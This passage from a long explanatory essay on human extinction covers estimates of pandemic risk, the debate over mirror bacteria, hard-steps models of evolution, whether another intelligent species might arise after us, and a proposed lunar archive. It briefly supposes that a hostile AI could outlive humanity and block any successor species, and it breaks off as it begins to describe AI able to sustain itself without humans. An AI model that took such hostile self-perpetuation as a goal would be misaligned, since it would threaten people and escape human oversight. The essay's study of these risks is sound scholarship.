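| Terrorism | about 1 in 700,000 |
| War | about 1 in 2 million |

The survey's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 150 times as high as any of the calculated estimates. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may be unusually worried about them, and nobody had tested how good the participants were at such forecasts. Their figure for natural pandemics looks too high, because it is nearly five times the tighter limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later derived for all natural hazards combined. However, air travel might have made disease more dangerous than it was for most of the period that limit is based on.

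The calculated figures depend on guesses too. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in ten attacks with 5 billion dead would lead to extinction, but they have no evidence for this coupling between collapse and extinction. Rodriguez would consider one in ten much too high, since she thinks extinction is very unlikely even if 90 per cent of people die. The figure of 1 in 10,000 for research accidents covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. However, all these calculations may understate the risk, because they use past data and so leave out the spread of cheaper and more powerful biotechnology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that the true risk could be many orders of magnitude higher or lower.

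In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century much higher, at 1 in 30. His figure includes collapses from which civilisation never recovers, so someone could accept it and still think that some people would survive most such catastrophes.

### How a milder pandemic could end a civilisation

A civilisation could fail after far fewer deaths. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two scenarios in which disease stops the supply of food, water, power and policing. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a very deadly and contagious disease infects essential workers while everyone else stays at home. If too many of these workers die or refuse to work, households run short of food and water. People then go out for supplies, which spreads the disease and disrupts services further.

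Fear might be enough to start this. An engineer who believes that going to the power station will kill her children will probably stay at home, even if the true risk is low or falling.

In a "stealth" pandemic, an infection spreads with few or no symptoms and causes death or disability years later. By the time anyone notices, most of humanity may have caught it, including the people who run essential services. Society's survival then depends largely on researchers finding a treatment before those people fall ill.

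Vaccines would probably come too late to prevent a wildfire pandemic. During COVID-19, it took 586 days to develop vaccines and deliver them to a billion people, while the Omicron variant infected about half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Gopal and colleagues propose giving essential workers protective equipment much better than ordinary masks, so they could keep working while others waited at home. Against a stealth pandemic, they recommend routine genetic monitoring to find new infections early, along with better ventilation and germicidal lights in buildings.

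They estimate that losing the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser would by itself cause 3 billion people to starve. The estimate applies better to a pandemic that scares workers away from their jobs than to one that kills most people, because the food shortage is greatest when there are still 8 billion people to feed.

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models a future in which many people have the means to cause a collapse. If E people each have a yearly chance P of using those means, the median time until one of them does is about

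0.7 / (E × P)

The model's potential attackers are the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years. If each had a one in 10 million chance of attacking in a given year, the median time left for civilisation would be about 39 years. At one in 100 million, it would be about 390 years. These figures are hard to take literally, because the model assumes that all of those researchers could end civilisation and that no attempt would fail.

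Sotos notes that his model could be applied to extinction instead of the end of civilisation. The two would behave differently, though, because a collapse would close the laboratories and so prevent most later attacks. If one in a thousand of the attacks that could end civilisation would also kill everyone, the chance that the species ends if civilisation does would be 0.1 per cent. That chance would be the same however many people had the means, because there would usually be only one successful attack. Wider access to biotechnology would bring the collapse sooner without making it more likely to kill everyone.

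### What makes mirror bacteria different

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse so many molecules at once.

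In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to make one, and most had doubted at first that it could be very dangerous. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that mirror bacteria could escape many of the defences that keep ordinary bacteria under control.

Immune systems identify microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. A receptor fits a bacterial molecule roughly as a lock fits a key, and a mirror-image key would not turn the same lock. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that almost all the microbial molecules known to set off human receptors are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images. Laboratory work on mirror proteins gives some support to the concern that the immune system could miss mirror bacteria, since the body has trouble breaking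 these proteins down and does not reliably make antibodies against them. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed their host.

The same weakness could affect other species. A virus usually has to match its host closely, which is why a disease can be confined to humans. A mirror bacterium might not need to, because many animals and plants could fail to recognise it. Plant defences also depend on molecules fitting together, and The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* warns that the effect would be devastating if major food crops were susceptible.

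Outside their hosts, bacteria die in huge numbers from viruses called phages, from microscopic predators and from antibiotics that competing microbes release. Natural phages could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the predators and antibiotics might not harm them. Mirror bacteria could then persist in soil and water, travel with the animals they infected, and expose people repeatedly. A human-only disease, by contrast, disappears when the last infected person dies or recovers.

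Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not predict human extinction. A longer technical report that accompanied the warning, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, adds that mirror bacteria might drive vulnerable species extinct, and that losing keystone species, on which many others depend, could cause further disruption.

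Treatment could protect some people. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that a few existing antibiotics might work and that researchers should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines. Making and distributing enough of them would be very hard, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

### The dispute over survival in the wild

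The main scientific objection is that mirror bacteria might starve. The 2026 preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* uses models of competition, metabolism and ecological networks to examine whether they could establish themselves in nature. According to Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?*, the modelling suggests that natural cells would outcompete them. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, so they would need a large supply of mirror nutrients or a new way to feed themselves.

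Adamala and colleagues had already considered this problem. They argue that many environments, including the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough nutrients without handedness for common bacteria to grow. Yasmine Belkaid, one of the scientists behind the warning, told AAI that this was among their most important findings.

Much of the disagreement is about whether mirror bacteria's lower death rate would make up for their poorer diet. In an invented example, 100 natural cells produce 100 new cells a day and lose 100 to predators and viruses, so their number stays the same. If 100 mirror cells produce only 40 new cells but lose 20, their number grows by a fifth each day. But if natural cells use up most of the nutrients that both kinds can eat, the mirror cells might produce only 10 while still losing 20, and they would die out. A model can show which outcome follows from given assumptions,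 but nobody has measured the actual rates because mirror bacteria do not exist.

Mirror bacteria that compete poorly in soil could still be dangerous inside a patient, where the immune system normally controls bacteria. But if they could not survive outdoors, survivors might only have to avoid infected people and animals until the outbreak ended. Whether mirror bacteria can survive outdoors therefore matters a great deal to whether the species survives, even if it makes less difference to the first people infected.

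Specialists remain divided. The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject in September 2025, and their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) offers no consensus. Participants said important evidence was missing on how immune systems would respond, whether natural predators could eat mirror cells and whether the cells could survive in the wild. Some pointed out that reversed amino acids and sugars already occur in nature, so some organisms may already be able to deal with them. Others noted that the bacteria scientists study are the ones that succeeded, so they may make a new kind seem more likely to succeed than it would be.

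AAI also reports a more general objection from David Perrin, that the danger is inflated, and Zhu (2025), who works on mirror-image molecules, describes the barriers facing mirror organisms as "monumental". Difficulties in the laboratory are a reason to think the catastrophe is less likely, but not that it would be milder if it happened.

### What scientific and government bodies have decided

Adamala and colleagues recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted and that funders refuse to pay for it. They did not ask for new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine and cannot reproduce.

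Several bodies have since taken a similar position. In February 2025, nearly 100 experts at the Spirit of Asilomar biotechnology meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to ECOticias. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March that the ability to develop it was growing, BBC Science Focus reports.

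None of these recommendations binds a laboratory. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that major scientific bodies did not immediately impose a moratorium. United Nations University has proposed a global forum to agree on which research steps nobody should take, and RAND has drawn up a prevention strategy for the United States.

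There is probably still time to agree on something stronger. WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and two of the scientists behind the warning, writing in Think Global Health, estimate 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that prevention has a better chance here than it had with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a military advantage and already existed when scientists raised the alarm. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to offer few benefits that researchers could not get in safer ways. But a ban would have to last indefinitely, and the work it forbids would probably become easier.

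### What each would leave behind

The table compares a human-only pandemic severe enough to end civilisation with mirror bacteria that behave as the 2024 warning fears.

| | Human-only pandemic | Mirror bacteria that spread worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Human survivors | Probably millions or more, who are safe once the disease dies out | Unknown, and still at risk from soil, water and animals |
| Working infrastructure | Undamaged at first, but short of trained staff | Undamaged at first, but short of staff and perhaps of food |
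| Surviving ecosystems | Nearly all | Perhaps badly damaged, with permanent losses |
| Animals from which another intelligent species might evolve | Nearly all, including the other apes | Fewer, depending on which groups are vulnerable |

Neither a human-only pandemic nor mirror bacteria would destroy machines directly, as a nuclear war would. After a human-only pandemic, survivors would still have tools, fuel, metal and books, as well as fields and livestock that could feed them. Even if a great many people died, the survivors would be much better placed to rebuild than those of a nuclear winter.

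If mirror bacteria spread, the same power stations and libraries might be of little use to people whose crops kept failing. Unlike a nuclear winter, mirror bacteria might never go away. Some species would probably resist them, since the warning concerns a substantial fraction of animals and plants rather than all. Nobody knows whether wheat, cattle or humans would be among the resistant species.

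If a human-only disease drove humans extinct, almost every other animal lineage would survive, along with whatever chance there is that one of them would evolve an intelligence like ours. Mirror bacteria could also wipe out some of those lineages and change the conditions in which the others evolved.

### How much refuges would help

A refuge against a human-only disease has to keep infected people out until the disease dies out or someone develops a treatment. Islands can do this, and Boyd and Wilson rank Australia, New Zealand and Iceland as the best island refuges from a pandemic. In most pandemics such refuges would save many lives without affecting whether the species survives, because plenty of people would survive elsewhere. They matter for extinction only if the disease kills all or nearly all of the people elsewhere.

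In that case, several refuges would be much better than one, as long as no single cause could make them all fail. A stealth pandemic could do that, because infected people might already be inside when the borders closed. A refuge whose residents had been isolated from the outside world for years would be safer than one that people entered after the pandemic was detected.

A few thousand people in a refuge could not keep a modern civilisation running. But when they came out, they would find seeds, animals, metal and books. Refuges would therefore make extinction less likely and improve the chance of recovery, provided the residents included people who could farm, read technical manuals and teach.

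Waiting in a refuge might not work against mirror bacteria. If the bacteria persisted outdoors, the refuge would have to filter its air, clean its water and grow its food in protected buildings for as long as the danger lasted, possibly for ever. Filters wear out and buildings leak, so the residents would need factories and spare parts. Drugs, vaccines and resistant crops might allow people to live more normally in some places, but only if people could keep producing them as the bacteria evolved.

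People in such refuges would depend on industry far more than a Maya farmer or a Tasmanian forager did. If their civilisation failed, they could not return to subsistence farming, because the fields would be dangerous. Small sealed communities could preserve the species for a time, but P(species ends | civilisation ends) would therefore be close to 1 for the people living in them. The odds of survival would be much better if some people had natural resistance, if enough crops survived, or if the bacteria starved in the wild.

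## Another species building a civilisation after humans

If all humans died and most other life survived, another species might one day build cities and machines. The chance depends on how hard it is for evolution to produce a technological species, how long Earth stays fit for large animals, and which other species died out with us. This would probably take millions of years. Our libraries and factories would be gone by then, so the new civilisation would almost certainly replace ours rather than continue it.

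### How long Earth will suit complex life

The Sun is slowly growing brighter, which warms the Earth and speeds up weathering. In this process, rainwater and carbon dioxide dissolve rock, and rivers carry the carbon to the sea, where it is buried as limestone. This leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, and plants will eventually have too little to live on. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that this would happen in about 100 million years. Most later studies have estimated between 500 million and 1.3 billion years.

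Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raise the estimated time left for land plants to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. They rely on recent evidence that weathering responds less to temperature than earlier studies assumed. They also assume hardier plants. In their model, C4 plants, a group that includes maize and many tropical grasses, can live on about 3 parts per million of carbon dioxide. One grass that grows on volcanically heated ground survives repeated exposure to 65 °C with the help of a fungus. As plants decline in the model, their roots put less carbon dioxide into the soil, so weathering slows and carbon dioxide in the air stops falling for a time. Land plants eventually die of heat rather than a lack of carbon dioxide. If weathering does depend strongly on temperature, they could still die out in about 550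 million years.

These limits are for plants, and large animals would probably reach theirs much sooner. In one of the model's long-lived futures, the average surface temperature is about 54 °C after 1.6 billion years, which no mammal could survive for long. But the model treats the planet as a single point, so it cannot show whether the poles or high mountains would stay cool enough for animals. Trees and most crops belong to the other main group, C3 plants, which disappear after 500 to 800 million years in the two futures the team describes in detail.

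Mammals may face a crisis even earlier. Alexander Farnsworth and colleagues (2023) simulated the climate of the next supercontinent, which should form in about 250 million years, and found that only 8 to 16 per cent of its land would be habitable for mammals. Toby Ord estimates that complex life has about 500 million years left. For animals, that is a reasonable middle estimate, and a billion years is an optimistic one.

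### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life. Stars and living things evolve through unrelated processes, so he saw no reason for the two timescales to be so close. If intelligence usually evolves quickly, it should have appeared while Earth was young. If it usually takes far longer than a planet lasts, most planets never produce it, and the few that do will tend to produce it late. Carter thought the second possibility fitted our case much better.

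He proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more *hard steps*. A hard step is a transition that intelligence requires and that is, as he put it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a step has a small constant chance λ of happening each year. The chance that it has happened after t years is then roughly λt, and the chance that n such steps have happened in order is proportional to tⁿ. On planets where all the steps succeed within the habitable lifetime L, the last one happens on average at

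n / (n + 1) × L

This leaves L / (n + 1) of the lifetime still to run. Dividing the time taken by the time left gives a simple estimate of the number of steps:

n = time taken / time left

Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago, so the estimate depends on how much time remains.

| Time left for complex life | Estimated hard steps |
|---|---|
| 5 billion years, the rest of the Sun's main life | about 1 |
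| 1.86 billion years | 2.4 |
| 1 billion years | 4.4 |
| 500 million years | 8.8 |

A longer future therefore suggests that fewer steps were hard. Graham and colleagues think two or three may be a better estimate than the usual four or five. They add that intelligence could still be extremely rare, because a single step can be improbable enough to make it so.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) reversed the calculation by fixing the number of steps and estimating how long each one usually takes. Their four steps were the origin of life, the first complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. Before looking at the dates, they allowed the average wait for each step to be anything from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to far longer than the age of the universe.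 They gave every order of magnitude in that range the same weight. They then corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all four steps occurred.

They concluded that the average waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This result depends partly on their starting assumptions, which allowed waits many orders of magnitude longer than Earth's lifetime, and the dates could not rule these out. They accept that much more conservative starting assumptions could lead to the opposite conclusion, and that it is hard to choose an uncontroversial upper limit on the waits.

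### The step that would have to happen again

If a disaster killed only humans, evolution would not have to start from nothing. Complex cells, sex and animals with large brains would all still exist, and only the last step would need to happen again. If that step takes T years on average and R years remain, the chance that it happens in time is

1 − e^(−R/T)

With a billion years left, the chance of a second technological species is 63 per cent if the average wait for one is a billion years, 9.5 per cent if it is 10 billion and 1 per cent if it is 100 billion. That chance could therefore be good even if several earlier steps in Earth's history were very improbable, as long as the last step was easy.

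The fossil record gives little evidence of how hard it was for intelligence, the last step, to evolve. When all the hard steps happen to fit within a planet's lifetime, they tend to be spread fairly evenly through it, even if some were much less probable than others. We would therefore expect a gap of a billion years before intelligence whether that step usually takes 10 billion years or 10 trillion.

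A worse disaster might undo earlier steps as well. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add such setbacks to Carter's model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. If complex life is easier to destroy than simple life, the later steps come closer together on planets that complete them all, because a long delay would have given a catastrophe time to undo the earlier ones. On that account, a short gap before the final step would not show that the step was easy either.

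### Whether any of the steps were hard

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard. Supporters of Carter's model point to transitions that apparently happened only once: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues offer two reasons other than difficulty why a transition might look unique.

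An evolutionary step may seem to have happened only once because the evidence of other cases has vanished. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of themselves, in the ancestor of algae and land plants. They then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done something very similar around 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

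The other reason is that the first success may block later ones. A new kind of organism can fill the available niche, or change the planet so much that nothing else can follow the same route. Humans might be an example, since human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives, and *Homo sapiens* may have driven the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether our ancestors caused the Neanderthals to disappear. If competition from humans is holding other species back, our extinction would remove that obstacle.

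Mills and colleagues also explain differently why humans appeared so late. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. The air reached these levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so neither people nor industry was possible for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history. Any species that came after us would already have this oxygen.

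This explains why no animal was smelting iron a billion years ago. It doesn't explain why, as far as anyone knows, none did so before humans during the 400 million years when the air was suitable and the land was full of large animals. Some other condition may have been missing, or the last step may be hard. Mills and colleagues present a rival to Carter's explanation but don't claim to have refuted his. Astronomers could test theirs, since oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets if the early steps are easy. But only signs of alien technology would show that the last step is easy too.

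### Apes, crows and octopuses

Living animals provide more direct evidence about the last step. Apes and crows use tools and solve puzzles, and dogs, wolves and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses also use tools, and their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm, so the two groups must have evolved their intelligence separately. Mills and colleagues cite a review by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke that found no higher mental ability in humans without a precursor in other animals.

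The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris goes further and, according to Big Think, regards self-aware intelligence as a likely outcome of evolution, like the eyes, wings and streamlined bodies that have evolved independently in unrelated animals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount that the biologist Ernst Mayr thought human intelligence unlikely to evolve, because only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth developed it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that even if each route to intelligence is unlikely, there could be so many routes that one of them would probably succeed.

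Language may explain why humans developed technology and other intelligent animals did not. Some linguists think language depends on the ability to combine two items into a unit, combine that unit with another, and continue without limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if this ability needed a particular set of genes, none of them useful alone, it might almost never evolve. If each small improvement in communication helped the animals that had it, as each small improvement in an eye does, language would be much more likely to evolve again.

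Each of the leading candidates faces an obstacle. Octopuses cannot light fires under water, and most die within a few years, usually before they could teach their young. Crows learn from one another but have no hands. Chimpanzees have hands, live in groups and pass on skills, so they seem closest to building a civilisation, but they are already endangered, and many disasters that killed every human would kill them too. The evidence from animals makes it likely that Earth will keep producing clever species for as long as it can support them, but it does not show how often such species develop technology.

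Big Think uses the Aldabra rail, a flightless bird on an atoll in the Indian Ocean, to illustrate how another species capable of civilisation could evolve. Rising seas drowned the whole population. When the water fell, birds of the parent species flew in from Madagascar, and their descendants lost the power of flight again. This is weak evidence about humans, because the rail's parent species had survived nearby, while ours is long extinct, and because many island birds have lost the ability to fly. Ord told the magazine that re-evolution was "a much smaller chance than people imagine", while the article calls the return of intelligence an overwhelmingly safe bet, but neither gives a calculation.

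### An estimate from one success

A commenter in an online discussion about recovery from catastrophe did attempt a calculation. He imagined a repeat of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, this time killing every human. Humans appeared about 66 million years after the original, so he took 66 million years as the average wait for an intelligent species. He then doubled it to 132 million years to allow for further impacts. If the wait follows an exponential distribution, the chance that no new intelligent species appears within t million years is

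e^(−t/132)

| Time left for complex life | Chance of no new intelligent species |
|---|---|
| 1,000 million years | 0.05% |
| 500 million years | 2.3% |
| 100 million years | 47% |

The commenter used only the first row. The others show how much depends on the time left, even if the average wait is right.

The doubling does not follow from his assumptions. In an exponential distribution, the chance of success in the next million years does not depend on how much time has already passed, so another impact would not cause a setback and the average would stay at 66 million years. This mistake makes his estimate more cautious, but the 66 million year figure is a much bigger problem.

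Humans are the only intelligent species we know of that evolved after a mass extinction. Imagine a million planets on which small mammals have just survived an impact. If an intelligent species takes 66 million years to evolve on average, about 630,000 of the planets will produce one within 66 million years. If it takes 66 billion years on average, about 1,000 will. In both cases, each of those species can look back and count one success in one attempt, so it can't tell from that count whether intelligence was nearly inevitable or a freak accident.

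The date when human intelligence appeared gives a little more information, but what it suggests depends on where we start counting, and nothing in the data requires starting at the dinosaurs' extinction. If intelligence is extremely improbable but appears anyway, it is about equally likely to appear at any point in the habitable period. If we count from the extinction and assume another billion habitable years, humans arrived 66 million years into a period of 1,066 million. An average wait of 132 million years makes such an early arrival about five times as probable as an enormously long average wait does. But animals of most major groups had already appeared about 540 million years ago. If we count from then, an average wait of 132 million years makes our arrival date about five times less probable than an enormously long average wait does.

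Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prove more generally that as the assumed waits grow without limit, the probability of seeing the dates we see levels off above zero. Therefore, no list of dates from a single successful planet can rule out extreme improbability.

Choosing a later milestone gives even stranger numbers. The same commenter noted that humans and chimpanzees separated about 5.5 million years ago. If 5.5 million years were the average wait for a successor, the chance of none appearing in a billion years would be about 1 in 10^79. He accepted that the true chance must be higher, because the model may be wrong. Another participant gave a 20 per cent chance that some unknown obstacle would prevent intelligence from returning, then lowered it because primates had become civilised so quickly, but that speed is open to the same objection.

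Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study ways to survive global catastrophes, estimate that the next civilisation would appear between 7 and 600 million years from now. Their lower limit is the time since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, and their upper limit is when they expect Earth to become uninhabitable. They think about 100 million years is most likely, roughly the time rodent-like mammals would need to evolve into something like primates again. These dates apply only if a new civilisation appears. Present evidence is so limited that someone could defend either a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of a successor species.

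### Impacts, exploding stars and vacuum decay

The chance also depends on which animals survive. Natural disasters that could kill every human differ enormously in how much else they would destroy.

| Event | How often | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | About every 6 million years | Most kinds of animal, and probably many people |
| Asteroid about 10 km across | Roughly every 100 million years | Small land animals, birds, crocodiles and much sea life |
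| Supernova within about 25 light years | Once or twice in a billion years | Life in deep water and underground, and many land animals |
| Impact that boils the oceans | No known object is on course | At most, microbes deep in the rock |
| Vacuum decay | Probably less than once in 10^58 years | Nothing |

A large impact kills mainly by filling the sky with dust and soot, so its effects resemble a severe nuclear winter. The impact 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species, including nearly every land animal heavier than 25 kilograms. Our ancestors survived because they were small and could live on insects, seeds and decaying matter. A repeat would remove the great apes but leave rats, crows and octopuses, and it would preserve most of the evolutionary history that humans depended on.

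A supernova, the explosion of a star, would do most of its damage by depleting the ozone layer. Neil Gehrels and colleagues calculated in 2003 that a supernova would have to be within about 26 light years to double the ultraviolet light reaching the ground, and that one occurs that close about 1.5 times in a billion years. Gamma-ray bursts, which are narrower and more powerful beams from certain dying stars, can do similar harm from much farther away. Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez estimated in 2014 that there was about a 50% chance that one caused a mass extinction in the past 500 million years. Ultraviolet light damages plankton and crops but hardly reaches the deep sea, so octopuses might do better than apes. People could shelter indoors, but finding food would be harder.

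Sterilising the planet is far harder than wiping out humans. David Sloan, Rafael Alves Batista and Abraham Loeb concluded in 2017 that an event would have to boil the oceans to kill all tardigrades, microscopic animals that tolerate extreme heat, cold and radiation. A supernova could do that only from within 0.14 light years, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away. But if tardigrades were the only animals left, evolution might not have time to produce another animal with a large brain.

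Vacuum decay would leave no world for another species to live in. Some theories of particle physics imply that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. If a bubble of the lower state formed anywhere, it would expand at almost the speed of light, too fast for anyone to see it coming, and destroy everything in its path by changing the laws that hold atoms together. Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated in 2018, with 95 per cent confidence, that the universe should last more than 10^58 years, provided that no undiscovered particles change the result.

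In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom calculated a limit on how often sterilising catastrophes happen, without relying on particle theory. Human survival is biased evidence here too, so they used the date of Earth's formation instead. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before a catastrophe reached them. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that these catastrophes happen on average less than once in about a billion years. The limit covers vacuum decay, impacts and exploding stars, but not catastrophes that humans might set off themselves.

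### The pathogen and the asteroid

Differences like these could affect which dangers we should put the most effort into preventing. Harling (2020), in *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, compares an engineered pathogen that infects only humans with an asteroid 15 kilometres across. He supposes that the pathogen has a 1 per cent chance of striking in the next century and the asteroid 0.01 per cent, and that either would end humanity. If only harm to humans counts, the pathogen is 100 times as great a risk.

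He then supposes that no intelligent species would evolve afterwards in 70 per cent of cases after the pathogen and 95 per cent after the asteroid. The chance of losing intelligent life from Earth permanently becomes

pathogen: 1% × 0.70 = 0.7%

asteroid: 0.01% × 0.95 = 0.0095%

The pathogen is now about 74 times as great a risk. All of these figures are invented, but they illustrate how large the correction could be. The asteroid would become the greater risk only if a permanent loss were more than 100 times as likely after the asteroid as after the pathogen. Someone could believe that if they think intelligence almost always returns after a disease that kills only humans, but if they think it hardly ever returns, the pathogen would remain close to 100 times as great a risk.

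Harling wrote that each disaster would kill 99 per cent of people and so almost certainly drive humanity extinct. A commenter objected that the remaining 1 per cent would be about 78 million people, more than lived in the Roman Empire, with good farming methods and vast leftover supplies. Harling agreed that 99 per cent was probably too low. His comparison still works if the two starting figures stand for the chance of extinction itself, but the asteroid would have to be much worse than the one he describes. Because humans have stored food and can live almost anywhere, an impact that killed all of them would kill nearly every other large animal.

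The same reasoning applies to other causes of extinction. Mirror bacteria might wipe out many of the candidate species along with us, and a hostile AI might survive us and prevent any of them from taking our place.

Another objection is that a new species might not value what humans value. Suppose its civilisation would be worth a fraction v of ours, and q is the chance that no such species appears. Human extinction then destroys this share of the value at stake:

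1 − (1 − q) × v

| Value of the new civilisation compared with ours | Pathogen risk divided by asteroid risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 74 |
| 50% | 87 |
| 10% | 97 |
| None | 100 |

Harling replied that the new species' values would probably be much the same whichever disaster had killed us, so they should not affect the comparison between disasters. The table shows that they do, because the less valuable a successor would be, the less it matters whether one appears. Others in the discussion were more hopeful. One argued that a civilisation descended from cats would still care about power, sex and its young, as mammals do. Another saw no reason to expect a new species to have worse values than ours. Neither argument would reassure someone who values humanity for its own sake.

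### What could pass to them

Very little of our civilisation would last until a new species could study it. In 2018 the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank, one of Mills's co-authors, asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed millions of years ago. They named the idea the *Silurian hypothesis* after a race of intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*, and said they did not believe such a civilisation had existed.

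Cities cover less than 1 per cent of Earth's surface, and erosion would remove most of them. Fossils are rare, and a species that lasted only 100,000 years might leave none that anyone would find. Nearly all of the ocean floor is less than 180 million years old, because older crust has sunk back into the planet's interior. The main trace of industry would be a thin layer of rock with unusual chemistry. Burning coal and oil changes the proportions of different carbon atoms in the air and sea, and mining and farming spread metals and nitrogen. But natural events can leave similar marks. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the planet by several degrees and left a carbon signature much like the one humans are making now.

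Plastics and some synthetic chemicals, if they lasted, would be harder to mistake for anything natural. So would plutonium-244, which nuclear explosions produce in small amounts and which has a half-life of about 80 million years. Schmidt and Frank also noted that the longest-lasting civilisations may be the hardest to find, because they would have to use energy and materials more sparingly.

Mills and colleagues use the hypothesis to question whether humans are the first technological species on Earth. An earlier one would make the last step look much easier, but missing evidence is a poor reason to believe there was one. Early miners found rich coal and metal ore near the surface, which an earlier industry might well have taken, although erosion can expose new deposits over tens of millions of years.

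If another species took 100 million years to build a civilisation, new coal and oil would have formed by then, but one participant in the recovery discussion doubts that it would ever find more than humans started with. It might find much less. He also thinks that phosphorus scattered across the seabed may never collect again in deposits worth mining. The later species could therefore find evidence of humans in an unusual layer of rock, but inherit none of our knowledge and have fewer resources for developing its own.

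In a 2018 paper, Turchin and Denkenberger recommend burying an archive of human knowledge and DNA on the Moon for a later civilisation to find. The Moon has no rain, rivers or moving continents to destroy it, and lunar soil would protect it from small meteorites, radiation and swings in temperature. The archive would have to last about 100 million years, and people could send it cheaply as extra cargo on landers already bound for the Moon. A large geometric pattern of trenches or small craters would mark the place, so that astronomers with telescopes might notice it before their species could travel there. Turchin and Denkenberger also want the archive to explain how humanity died, perhaps with a record that continues until the end.

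A species able to reach the Moon would already have physics, engineering and industry, so it would need our textbooks much less than struggling human survivors would. A warning about what killed our civilisation might be more useful. Humans landed on the Moon in 1969, decades before they could engineer dangerous pathogens with any precision, and a similar warning from an earlier civilisation could have been very useful to them then. The new species would also gain our history and art, and perhaps answers to scientific problems it had not solved. It would have to decipher all of this without having met a human, from a storage medium that nobody has been able to test over such a long time.

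If they could read the archive and used what they learned, their civilisation would partly continue ours, after a gap far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that the newcomers might also use the DNA to bring humans back. Critics in the forum discussion expect that these humans would be few and have little control over their own lives, and that the newcomers might keep them mainly for study. Turchin replies that advanced societies tend to care more about other species and minority cultures as they mature, and that even a tiny share of a galaxy-wide civilisation's resources could support an enormous human population. He is generalising from one civilisation, and humans have not always treated the species in their care well.

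## Machines that could keep a civilisation running without humans

When the last human died, machines would already be in place, with our knowledge stored in them and our factories around them. A new species would take millions of years to build a civilisation and would inherit almost nothing from ours. Today's machines could not keep our factories running without people, so technological civilisation would end if humans died out now. If machines could supply their own power, parts and repairs, civilisation could continue after human extinction.

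### What self-sufficiency would take

Ajeya Cotra proposed a definition of this threshold in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support it, it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after "every human being suddenly dropped dead".

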